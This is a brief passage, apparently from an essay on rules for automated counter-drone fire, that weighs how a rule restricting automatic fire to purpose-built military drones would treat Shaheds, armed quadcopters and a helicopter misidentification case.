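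An automatic gun could probably still fire at a Shahed under this rule, because a Shahed is a weapon. Small quadcopters are harder to categorize because the same model can carry a camera or a grenade, so an armed one may be military by use and not by nature. A strict reading would require a person to decide whether to fire at many of the drones that most often trouble bases and police. The rule might also have changed the helicopter case, because a commander who had to limit automatic fire to purpose-built military drones would have needed to consider what else the classifier could mistake for one.
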